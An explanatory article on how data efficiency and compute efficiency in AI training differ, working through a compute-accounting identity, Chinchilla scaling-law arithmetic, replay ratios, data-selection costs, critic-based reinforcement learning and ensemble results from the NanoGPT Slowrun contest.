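# Data efficiency and compute efficiency in AI training: how they are related and why they differ

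## What do data efficiency and compute efficiency measure?

An AI system is data-efficient if it needs few examples to reach a given level of performance, and compute-efficient if it needs few arithmetic operations to do so. People easily confuse the two because training on less data usually takes less computation. But many methods reduce the number of examples needed by using more computation on each one, which can increase the total.

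Most current AI systems are neural networks, which compute their results through long chains of multiplications and additions that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. To set the parameters during training, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the training program calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors, then shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Each such shift is called a learning update. Data is measured in samples. A sample is a token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model, a picture for an image classifier, and one step of play for a game-playing agent. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

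With these units the definitions are short:

- data efficiency = 1 / (distinct samples needed to reach the target performance)
- compute efficiency = 1 / (FLOPs needed to reach the target performance)

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) uses the first definition for agents that play Atari games. "Sample efficiency" is another name for data efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the second definition. It counts the FLOPs that successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, which is the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

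### Why hold performance fixed?

Researchers can also fix the budget and compare scores, but a difference in scores is harder to interpret than a difference in the number of samples. Dorner points out that twice the score in a video game may not be twice as good in any meaningful sense. Accuracy has the same problem. Hernandez and Brown note that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The first cuts the number of errors about 500-fold, and the second cuts it by less than half.

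This choice ties every efficiency figure to one task and one target, and a small change in the target can change the figure a lot. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs (an epoch is one full pass over the training set) and took another 28 epochs to gain the last 0.3 percentage points. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet's full run. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the factor would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped at 62 epochs.

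### Counting the operations

A single piece of bookkeeping connects the two measures. The total compute of a training run is

C = D(g + r·f)

where D is the number of distinct samples, g the FLOPs it takes to produce one sample, r the number of times training uses each sample, and f the FLOPs per use. The bracket is the compute per sample. The formula makes no claim about learning. It holds for any run, provided that g, r and f are averages over that run. It does settle when saving data saves compute: a method that halves D also halves C if the bracket stays the same, and otherwise the result depends on how much the bracket grows.

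In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with randomly chosen tokens masked. They estimate that adding the masked version was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. It also required an additional pass through the network, which raises f. They present the method as a gain in data efficiency rather than compute efficiency.

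Using the formula requires an estimate of f. The usual rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early paper on *scaling laws*, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its training data. Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N FLOPs, roughly a multiplication and an addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out the corrections to the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N, so training takes about 6N FLOPs per token. The rule leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, but this term is small for most large models. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adjusts the rule for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, by counting only the active parameters.

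For a language model that learns from existing text, g is close to zero and r is the number of epochs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a real example, an unnamed "Model G" with 2.6 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. Here f is 6 × 2.6 billion, or 15.6 billion FLOPs, and 164 uses bring the compute per token to about 2.6 trillion FLOPs. Multiplied by 61 billion tokens, that makes roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. A model of the same size that read 10 trillion different tokens once would have used the same compute. If the two performed equally well, which is far from guaranteed, their compute efficiency would be the same and their data efficiency would differ by a factor of 164. (Many papers write C = 6ND with D standing for all tokens processed, repeats included.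 In the identity above, D counts each token once.)

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it receives. Each step produces a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Many agents store recent records in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it for learning updates, so one step can be used in several updates. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the replay ratio as the number of learning updates per step collected. DQN, the 2015 agent that much later work on Atari games builds on, has a replay ratio of 0.25, or one update for every four steps.

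Each update draws a batch of 32 records, so the average number of times each step is used is the replay ratio times the batch size, here 0.25 × 32 = 8. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) reports this average for DQN. It also notes that replay reduces the experience an agent needs but requires more computation and memory, which are often cheaper.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has one million parameters, uses DQN's settings and plays for 50 million steps. Choosing an action takes one run through the network, so g is about 2 million FLOPs, ignoring the compute needed to simulate the game. For f, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 FLOPs per parameter instead of 6, because agents of this type run the network several times to compute one error. So f is 10 million FLOPs, each step takes 2 + 8 × 10 = 82 million FLOPs,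 and the whole run takes 4.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

Doubling the replay ratio raises the compute per step to 162 million FLOPs. If the agent then reaches the same score with a third fewer steps, its data efficiency rises by half, but the run uses 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and compute efficiency falls by about a quarter. To keep compute efficiency the same, the agent would have to cut its steps by nearly half.

In both examples g hardly matters. It matters much more when a language model learns by reinforcement, because the model generates its own training samples and needs new ones as each update changes it. If training uses each generated token once, g is about 2N and f about 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOPs. Discarding samples raises generation's share. The European Commission tells developers who generate 100 private synthetic samples and keep the best 10 to count the compute for all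 100. For each token kept, g is then about 20N, more than three times f.

### Time, money, hardware and data quality

Generation takes up much more of the training time than these FLOP counts suggest, so its share of time is a poor guide to its share of compute. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 49% of the time per training step, and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Earlier measurements they cite range from 70% to over 90%. Part of the reason is that the chips spend much of this phase waiting for data. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the bottleneck to how fast the chips can load the model's parameters and stored context from memory.

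The European Commission gives a second way of estimating compute, from the hardware, as the number of chips times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve. Twice as many chips, or chips twice as fast, can finish the same training in half the time without changing C or D. In Atari research, training time fell while data use rose. By Dorner's figures, DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million screen images in 2015, and its successor MuZero took 12 hours for 20 billion in 2019. An agent with a higher replay ratio may do the reverse, using less data but taking longer to train. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) notes that additional updates have to run one after another, which lengthens training in a way that more chips cannot easily fix.

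Cost in dollars combines all of these factors. In DawnBench, a public contest for cheap and fast training, the price of reaching a set accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in about a year, a factor of 184. Dorner cautions that the factor may be 88, since another of the first entries cost only $1,113. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOPs needed for the same accuracy had fallen only about 10-fold, over several years. Faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware also pushed the price down. Developers still have to budget in money, so Rybkin and colleagues combine compute and data into a single total, C + δ·D, where δ is the price of one sample in units of compute. Because δ is tiny for a game simulator and large for a robot that breaks things, the two call for different replay ratios.

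Data efficiency is a property of the learning method, so it is distinct from the quality of the corpus. As *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses, two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ widely in redundancy, diversity and relevance to the task. A developer who switches to a cleaner corpus and reaches the target with half the tokens has halved D without improving the method, so a fair test compares methods using the same corpus and tokenizer. The tokenizer matters because, as *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) points out, the amount of text in a token varies. If each token holds more characters, the same corpus contains fewer tokens and takes less compute to process.

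Researchers also use the terms loosely. Hernandez and Brown, for example, use "data efficiency" to mean needing fewer epochs over the same images, which in the identity is a lower r with D unchanged.

### Who gains when systems need less data

The distinction matters in practice because data and compute are scarce for different people. A laboratory that must pay for an expensive medical test to get each sample cannot make up for a lack of data with faster chips. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if data efficiency improved for everyone. They describe performance as a curve that rises with the amount of data and eventually flattens. In one version of their model, an improvement makes each sample count as several. They include better sensors among the possible causes, so their notion of data efficiency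 partly reflects data quality. After an improvement, any given performance takes less data, which they call the access effect, and any given dataset yields better performance, which they call the performance effect.

Better data efficiency makes AI more useful in fields where data will always be scarce. Only a limited number of ancient-language fragments survive, and robots wear out and need resetting between attempts. It also gives access to firms with little data and to people with bad intentions. One system could already produce deepfakes, convincing forged videos of a person, from as few as 32 frames. But defenders gain access too, and Tucker and colleagues don't conclude whether misuse would rise or fall overall.

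Tucker and colleagues think all this only partly levels the field between large AI firms and newcomers, because the performance effect can favour large firms. If an improvement raises user engagement by 5%, the firm with the most users gains the most. Small improvements can also be valuable when a system is already highly reliable. For example, a system that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability completes on average 999 tasks before its first error instead of 99. And in a market where the best product wins all the customers, an improvement available to every firm doesn't change their ranking.

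Greater data efficiency also has mixed effects on privacy and safety. A firm that needs fewer records to infer that a customer is pregnant can learn more from the records it already has. It is less clear whether the firm would want to collect more. Tucker and colleagues argue that an additional sample is worth more if a model learns more from each one, but this depends on how error falls as data increases. If error falls as a power of the amount of data, as the common scaling laws for language models assume, greater data efficiency makes an additional sample less valuable. Greater data efficiency also makes it more practical for people to supervise AI systems, because human feedback is an especially expensive kind of data. But a small training set contains fewer rare cases, so developers may deploy systems that fail on unusual inputs.

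Tucker and colleagues leave the cost of computing out of their model, and this omission matters for the access effect. If a method lowers D without changing the compute per sample, a small firm needs less data and less compute. If it works by raising r or f, the firm needs less data but more chips for each sample, so compute partly replaces data as a barrier to entry. Their example is robots that train mostly in simulation, which need little real-world experience but a lot of computing and an investment in the simulator. They also recognize the opposite case. When developers use their compute to produce the training data, as in much of reinforcement learning, g is large, so needing fewer samples should save a great deal of compute.

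## How does needing less data lower training compute?

If a method cuts the amount of training data D by a factor of k and raises the compute per sample by a factor of m, total compute changes from C to C × m/k. This saves compute only when k is greater than m. If the compute per sample stays the same (m = 1), total compute falls by a factor of k.

The hypothetical game-playing agent with the doubled replay ratio fails this test because k is 1.5 and m is almost 2. Xu and colleagues' masked passages probably fail it too, since k was about 1.3 and m is about 2 if a masked passage takes as much compute to process as an intact one.

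### Paying to choose the data

Researchers have measured both the training compute that data selection saves and the compute that the selection itself uses. A developer who wants to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular task) often has a large pool of examples, only some of which are useful. Scoring every example and training on the best ones reduces the number of training samples, but the scoring uses compute on the whole pool, including the examples the developer discards.

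Suppose scoring the pool takes a fraction s of the compute needed to train on all of it for one epoch, and the developer then trains on 1/k of the pool. The total is 1/k + s of the full epoch's compute, so m = 1 + ks. Selection saves compute only if k > m, which means k > 1/(1 − s). If scoring takes as much compute as the full epoch (s = 1), no value of k saves compute.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested this on more than 600 fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One method scores each example by how well a language model already predicts it. This takes a forward pass, which uses about a third of the compute of training on the example. If the scoring model is as large as the trained one, s is therefore about 1/3, and the method has to cut the training data by more than a third to save compute. A more elaborate method, LESS, estimates how much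 training on each example would reduce the error on the target task. Scoring the pool of about 100 million tokens this way with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 8.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which is more than the roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁸ needed to train a model of that size on the entire pool.

When Yin and Rush compared methods at the same number of training tokens, LESS did best. But at the same total compute, it did worse than simple keyword matching, which uses almost no compute, for trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The compute-heavy methods did better only when the trained model had 70 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model scored the data. Yin and Rush estimate from fitted curves that scoring by predictability is worth the compute when the trained model is at least five times larger than the scoring model, and that LESS is worth it when the trained model is ten times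 larger. Reusing the scores for several tasks also helps, but LESS with the 7-billion-parameter model needed 20 tasks to outperform the methods that use less compute.

### The same result from a scaling law

So far the model has stayed the same size. A developer who needs less data might also want a larger or smaller model, and a scaling law shows whether that changes the result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

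L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. E is the minimum loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the additional loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the additional loss from training on only D tokens. The models trained on each token only once, so D counts distinct tokens and the compute is C = 6ND. The formula is widely known as the Chinchilla law, after a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to check it.

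The constants published for Chinchilla were wrong. They implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and rounding had made the errors worse. Their fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, with an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

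Now suppose an improvement makes each token count as k tokens. This k is a data multiplier, and the law becomes

L = E + A/N^a + B/(kD)^b

If D′ = kD, the loss is E + A/N^a + B/D′^b, which is the original law with D′ in place of D, and the compute is 6ND = 6ND′/k. To reach a given loss with the least compute, the developer has to choose the N and D′ that minimize 6ND′/k. Dividing by the constant k doesn't change which pair is best, so the optimal model size N and the optimal D′ are the same as before. The number of real tokens is D′/k, so data and compute both fall k-fold. If the improvement also multiplies the work per token by a constant m, the optimal model size is still the same, and the total compute is m/k times the old amount.

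A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is close to the optimum for its budget. With the constants above, limited size adds 0.357 to the loss and limited data adds 0.356, bringing the total loss to 2.53. The compute is 6 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. With k = 2, the same model reaches 2.53 after 10 billion tokens and 0.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Without the improvement, its loss after 10 billion tokens would be 2.63.

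The k-fold saving holds for any formula in which data enters only as kD and compute is proportional to ND, so it doesn't depend on this particular law being right. The exact losses do depend on the law a great deal. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to runs with more compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

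This result assumes that k is constant, but in practice k can vary with scale, as it can for optimizers, the rules that turn the calculated errors into learning updates. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compares optimizers by their "token multiplier", the number of tokens a baseline optimizer needs divided by the number the new one needs for the same loss. The paper notes that at a fixed model size this is also the compute multiplier, which is the k-fold result with m = 1. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the advantage of other optimizers over AdamW, a standard one, grows with the amount of data but shrinks with model size, to only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Such a multiplier favours a somewhat smaller model trained on more tokens, so the best size would no longer be exactly the same.

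Some large reported gains are reductions in the number of learning updates, rather than k or k/m. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, used detailed information about the curvature of the loss to reach the same loss with 5.4 times fewer updates than strong existing optimizers. They tested this on models of up to 150 million parameters to find out how much approximations that need less compute might eventually gain. One update can use more samples or more FLOPs than another, so the number of updates doesn't determine how much data or compute training used.

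Some direct evidence suggests that a multiplier on D is a reasonable form. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) deliberately corrupted up to 50% of the samples in their training sets and fitted a scaling law with an additional factor for quality. Quality is distinct from data efficiency, but it enters the formula in the same place as k. By their fitted exponents, corrupting half the samples was equivalent to losing about half the data in language modelling and a little under 40% in translation. In language modelling, the damage scaled as the formula predicts across a 100-fold range of dataset sizes. They take this as a sign that the model-size term doesn't depend on quality, but they couldn't test that directly because they used only one model size for each task.

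### Why saving compute need not save data

Lowering training compute doesn't by itself reduce the amount of data a model needs. The loss formula includes N and D but not the number of FLOPs needed to process a token. If engineers halve the operations the same model needs per token, compute halves, but the model still needs just as much text.

The same is true of an improvement that makes each parameter count for more. If each counts as h parameters, the law becomes E + A/(hN)^a + B/D^b, and substituting N′ = hN gives a compute of 6N′D/h. By the same reasoning as before, N′ and D stay as they were. The developer trains a model h times smaller on the same number of tokens, and compute falls h-fold. For the example model, the options are:

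| Improvement | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Compute (10²⁰ FLOPs) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 1.2 | 2.53 |
| Each token counts as two | 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.53 |
| Each token takes half the FLOPs | 1 | 20 | 0.6 | 2.53 |
| Each parameter counts as two | 0.5 | 20 | 0.6 | 2.53 |

All three improvements double compute efficiency, but only one improves data efficiency. Someone who knows only that compute halved can't tell which improvement caused it.

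Mixture-of-experts models come close to the last row. Hoffmann and colleagues describe them as having a large effective size for relatively few FLOPs, though the benefit seems to diminish for very large models. Compute efficiency can also improve while the data requirement rises, because developers can train a smaller model on more data. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and trained on more than four times as many tokens, yet it clearly outperformed Gopher with the same compute budget.

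Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, build this asymmetry into their method for measuring progress. They put both multipliers into the Chinchilla law and let each grow exponentially over time. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the two growth rates. For example, if improvements halved the tokens needed every 15 months and the parameters needed every 30 months, the compute needed would halve every 10 months. In this framework, compute efficiency grows at least as fast as data efficiency as long as parameter efficiency doesn't fall. However, the framework has no term for methods that save data by using more compute per token. With those methods, compute efficiency can grow more slowly than data efficiency, or fall.

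### When the samples themselves cost compute

When a language model learns from its own attempts at a task, generating a token takes g = 2N FLOPs and training on it once takes f = 6N. Training on each token twice raises the compute per token from 8N to 14N, so m is 1.75. If the developer keeps only 10 of every 100 attempts, g rises to 20N per kept token, and training twice raises the compute per kept token from 26N to 32N. This lowers m to 1.23, so a much smaller reduction in samples is enough to offset the additional training.

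If generation makes up a share s of the compute per sample and a method multiplies the rest by w, then compute per sample changes by a factor of m = s + (1 − s)w. As s approaches 1, m also approaches 1 for any reasonable w, and almost any reduction in the number of samples reduces training compute.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), Wei, Pu and colleagues at the company Scale AI measured this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared two ways of crediting actions for a reward that comes only at the end of an attempt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same task several times, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate partway through an attempt how much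 reward will follow, so it can credit individual actions. The critic helps the model learn more from each attempt, but training the critic takes extra compute.

The runs differed in how many attempts went into each learning update. With few attempts, the calculated update points in a direction that is partly random. Wei and colleagues measure how well it matches the ideal direction on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated, and they derive the approximation

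expected match ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here B is the number of attempts, ν measures the noise, and c is the match that would remain with unlimited attempts. A critic usually lowers ν, but an inaccurate one also lowers c, and more attempts cannot raise it again. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, GRPO's ν was about 4,000 when each attempt lasted 200 actions. The version of GRPO used there has a theoretical c of 1, so 1,024 attempts give a match of 0.45 and 65,536 attempts give 0.97, which leaves little noise for a critic to remove.

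A critic should therefore help less as batches grow, but keep helping at larger batch sizes when the task is noisier. Both predictions held. On Pendulum, where the agent must swing up a pole and balance it, GRPO needed as few as 4 attempts per update to beat the PPO variant that relied most heavily on its critic when each attempt lasted 5 actions, but 65,536 when each lasted 200.

In one set of the language-model runs, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. PPO with 128 attempts per update scored 33.8% on the test tasks, about the same as GRPO with 512 attempts (32.9%). The PPO run took an estimated 91 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), compared with 342 for GRPO. Here k is 4, and m is about 1.06 because the critic added only about 6% to the time per attempt. The estimate leaves out the critic's initial training, which was done once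 for several runs and took about 50 GPU-hours. Adding all of it to the PPO run would bring the total to only about 141.

When both methods used 2,048 attempts per update, they tied, so the critic no longer saved any attempts. It still had to be trained, and GRPO reached the same score with 18–29% less compute. Results were similar in mathematics, where PPO was better for small budgets and GRPO with 1,024 attempts per update had the highest average score. Wei and colleagues conclude that critics are useful mainly at small compute budgets.

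For the computer tasks, that conclusion is uncertain. In one variant, PPO with 512 attempts per update scored 38.8% on the test tasks, almost the same as GRPO with 2,048 (38.9%), so the critic may still have cut the number of attempts needed by three quarters. On the separate validation tasks, though, GRPO with 2,048 attempts scored 70.8%, against 62.3% for PPO with 512. Wei and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so it would take more runs to settle this.

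These figures also measure chip time, not FLOPs. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours on the computer tasks, much more than its share of the FLOPs. If m is measured in FLOPs, a critic that takes as much compute to train as the model itself would raise it to about 1.75. A fourfold saving in attempts would still reduce total FLOPs substantially, but a 1.5-fold saving would reduce GPU-hours while increasing FLOPs.

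### Where the saving goes

All of these savings assume a fixed level of performance, but developers rarely hold performance fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers often know their compute budget in advance, because they know how many chips they have and how long they can use them. With a set budget, an improvement that makes each token count as k tokens works like a budget k times larger. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate from their fit that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.513.

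For the example model with k = 2, this means 1.43 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, trained on 14 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. The loss falls from 2.53 to 2.45. Data use drops by 30% instead of 50%, and compute stays at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

Compute budgets have grown despite gains in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Over roughly the same period, the compute that developers used for training doubled about every 6 months.

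## Can a language model learn from less data by using more compute?

Yes, but each further reduction in data requires more compute than the one before. A developer can reach the same loss with less text by training a larger model, repeating the text several times during training, or training several models and averaging their predictions. The first reductions require little or no extra compute. A tenfold reduction has so far required at least tens of times as much compute.

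### A larger model on fewer tokens

For the example model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the model-size and data terms of the Chinchilla law are 0.357 and 0.356, which add up to 0.713. Halving the tokens multiplies the data term by 2^0.366 = 1.29, which raises it to 0.458. To keep the total at 0.713, the model-size term has to fall to 0.255, which takes about 2.65 billion parameters. Compute rises by a factor of 2.65/2, or about 1.3.

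The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, all with a loss of 2.53:

| Tokens (billions) | Parameters (billions) | Compute (example model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 286 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 48 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 20 |
| under 3 | no size is enough | – |

At about 3 billion tokens the data term alone reaches 0.713, so even an infinitely large model couldn't reach the target. A similar limit applies at every scale. When a model makes the best use of its compute, shifting a little compute between size and data doesn't change the loss, which means that a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b. The two terms then add up to (1 + b/a) times the data term, and the most that model size alone can save is a factor of (1 + b/a)^(1/b). With these constants, that is about 7. (The example model isn't exactly at the optimum, so its limit is 6.7.)

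These figures are illustrative. A model with 22 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens has about a quarter of a token per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use, and small errors in the exponents greatly change the lower rows. The law also assumes that a larger model always helps, which is false when text is scarce and training is otherwise unchanged.

### Repeating the text

Training on the same text more than once can save data with less compute than using a larger model. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found up to four passes over the same text to be almost as good as the same number of fresh tokens, with gains falling off quickly after that. Four passes over 5 billion tokens take the same compute as one pass over 20 billion, so if the two work about equally well, the developer saves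 three quarters of the data with no additional compute. According to the table, a larger model would need 5.5 times the compute for the same saving.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) later found that too many passes over the data raise the loss, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues' formula assumes that every additional pass lowers it at least slightly. The paper notes that Muennighoff's team knew of runs where the loss rose and left most of them out when fitting the formula. It also found that changes to training make many more passes useful.

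### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They first tried the standard approach, tuning the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each update) for models of different sizes. With too many epochs or parameters, the models overfitted, meaning they memorized the training text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss they reached this way was about 3.75.

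The most effective fix for a single model was much stronger *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and so makes it harder for the network to memorize. For the two largest models the best value was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With the setting tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The 3.43 is the asymptote, the loss that the formula predicts for an infinitely large model.

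Kim and colleagues reached an even lower loss with an ensemble. They trained several models that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text, then averaged the models' predictions. With models of 300 million parameters each, the loss approached 3.34 as more models were added. Three of them, with 900 million parameters in total, beat the predicted loss of an infinitely large single model. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier theory to explain this. Text often contains several clues to the same answer, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models pick up different ones.

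The best settings for a member of a large ensemble differed from those for a single model. Longer training with weaker weight decay made each member overfit more but lowered the ensemble's asymptotic loss from 3.34 to 3.27. Also letting the size of the members grow without limit lowered it to 3.17. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that loss.

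Nobody can train infinitely many infinitely large models, so the 5.17 figure rests on two extrapolations, one built on the other. The models that were actually trained gave smaller but still large factors of 2.09 for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for an ensemble of five.

To see whether the gain would last with more text, they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the formula A/D^α + E, where D is the number of tokens, to each recipe's best loss. The exponents α were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the minimum losses E were between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share α and E exactly, the ratio of the data they need to reach the same loss is (A₁/A₂)^(1/α), which is the same for any amount of data. The fits are therefore consistent with a constant data multiplier. But current frontier models train on more than ten thousand times as much text as the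 largest of these experiments, and four points per recipe are weak evidence about what happens at that scale.

An ensemble of eight also takes eight times as much compute to run as one member. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from another model's output. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generated text, and a student the size of one member trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without distillation. The student therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss and took an eighth of the compute to run, though generating the text and training the student added to the training compute.

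### What did the saving cost?

Kim and colleagues' rule for ensemble members implies 16 epochs for models of this size, so the ensemble of five processed 5 × 16 × 200 million = 16 billion tokens in training. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that is roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The standard recipe would have needed 750 million distinct tokens to reach the same loss. If it used a model with 0.6 to 1.4 billion parameters for four to eight epochs, it would have taken between 1.1 × 10¹⁹ and 5.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The ensemble therefore used roughly 3 to 12 times as much compute to reach the same loss with less data.

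In another experiment, training on less data may also have reduced compute. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, an existing 3-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

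Four models were enough to reach 40.4%. Together they process 16 billion tokens per epoch, so if each made no more than four passes, training them took less compute than one pass over 73 billion tokens. But part of the gain came from better settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, while the run on 73 billion tokens used the original settings. With equal tuning, that run might have scored higher than the ensemble.

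The extra compute required is easier to see in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest run by the research company Q Labs to reach the lowest loss using only 100 million tokens of web text. Some categories limit training time, and one leaves it almost unlimited. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, had matched with 100 million tokens what a standard model would need 1 billion tokens to achieve.

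The "standard model" is nanochat, an open-source program for training small language models. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Q Labs, gives nanochat's loss at token counts from 100 million to 2 billion, using the best of three model sizes at each count. The data saving is the number of tokens nanochat needs to reach the same loss, divided by 100 million.

These reference losses and the contest's published training times give rough estimates of how much more compute it takes to learn from less data. The estimates below assume that the Nvidia H100 chips ran at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. They also assume that the reference model had 1 billion parameters, roughly the size of the largest nanochat model used, and was trained on its data once.

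| Slowrun entry | Loss | Data saving | Compute (FLOPs) | Compute relative to nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute record, April 2026 | 3.332 | 4.4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 1-hour record, April 2026 | 3.195 | 6.1 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 |
| 2-hour record, May 2026 | 3.144 | 7.5 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 |
| Ensemble of ten, March 2026 | 3.045 | 10 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 170 |

If smaller nanochat models did best at some of these token counts, the true ratios are higher. Even so, larger data savings clearly took far more compute. Cutting the data by a factor of 4.4 took about as much compute as training on the additional text would have, while cutting it by a factor of 10 took more than a hundred times as much.

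Only part of the reduction in data comes from using more compute on each token. Mandal and colleagues' own model, with 1.8 billion parameters, reached a loss of 3.80 after a single pass over the 100 million tokens. Nanochat needs about 230 million tokens to reach that loss, so their model was 2.3 times as data-efficient before it repeated any data. Differences in model size, architecture and optimizer probably explain most of this advantage, which may shrink with more data. These differences also help explain why the 15-minute entry seems to need almost no extra compute.

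### Making the exchange cheaper

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given saving in data. Mandal and colleagues produce many models from one training run. They repeatedly raise the learning rate, which pushes the model away from its current solution, then lower it so that the model settles into a new one, and save a copy each time. Each new copy learns from both the text and the predictions of the copy before it. They then use a small amount of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average.

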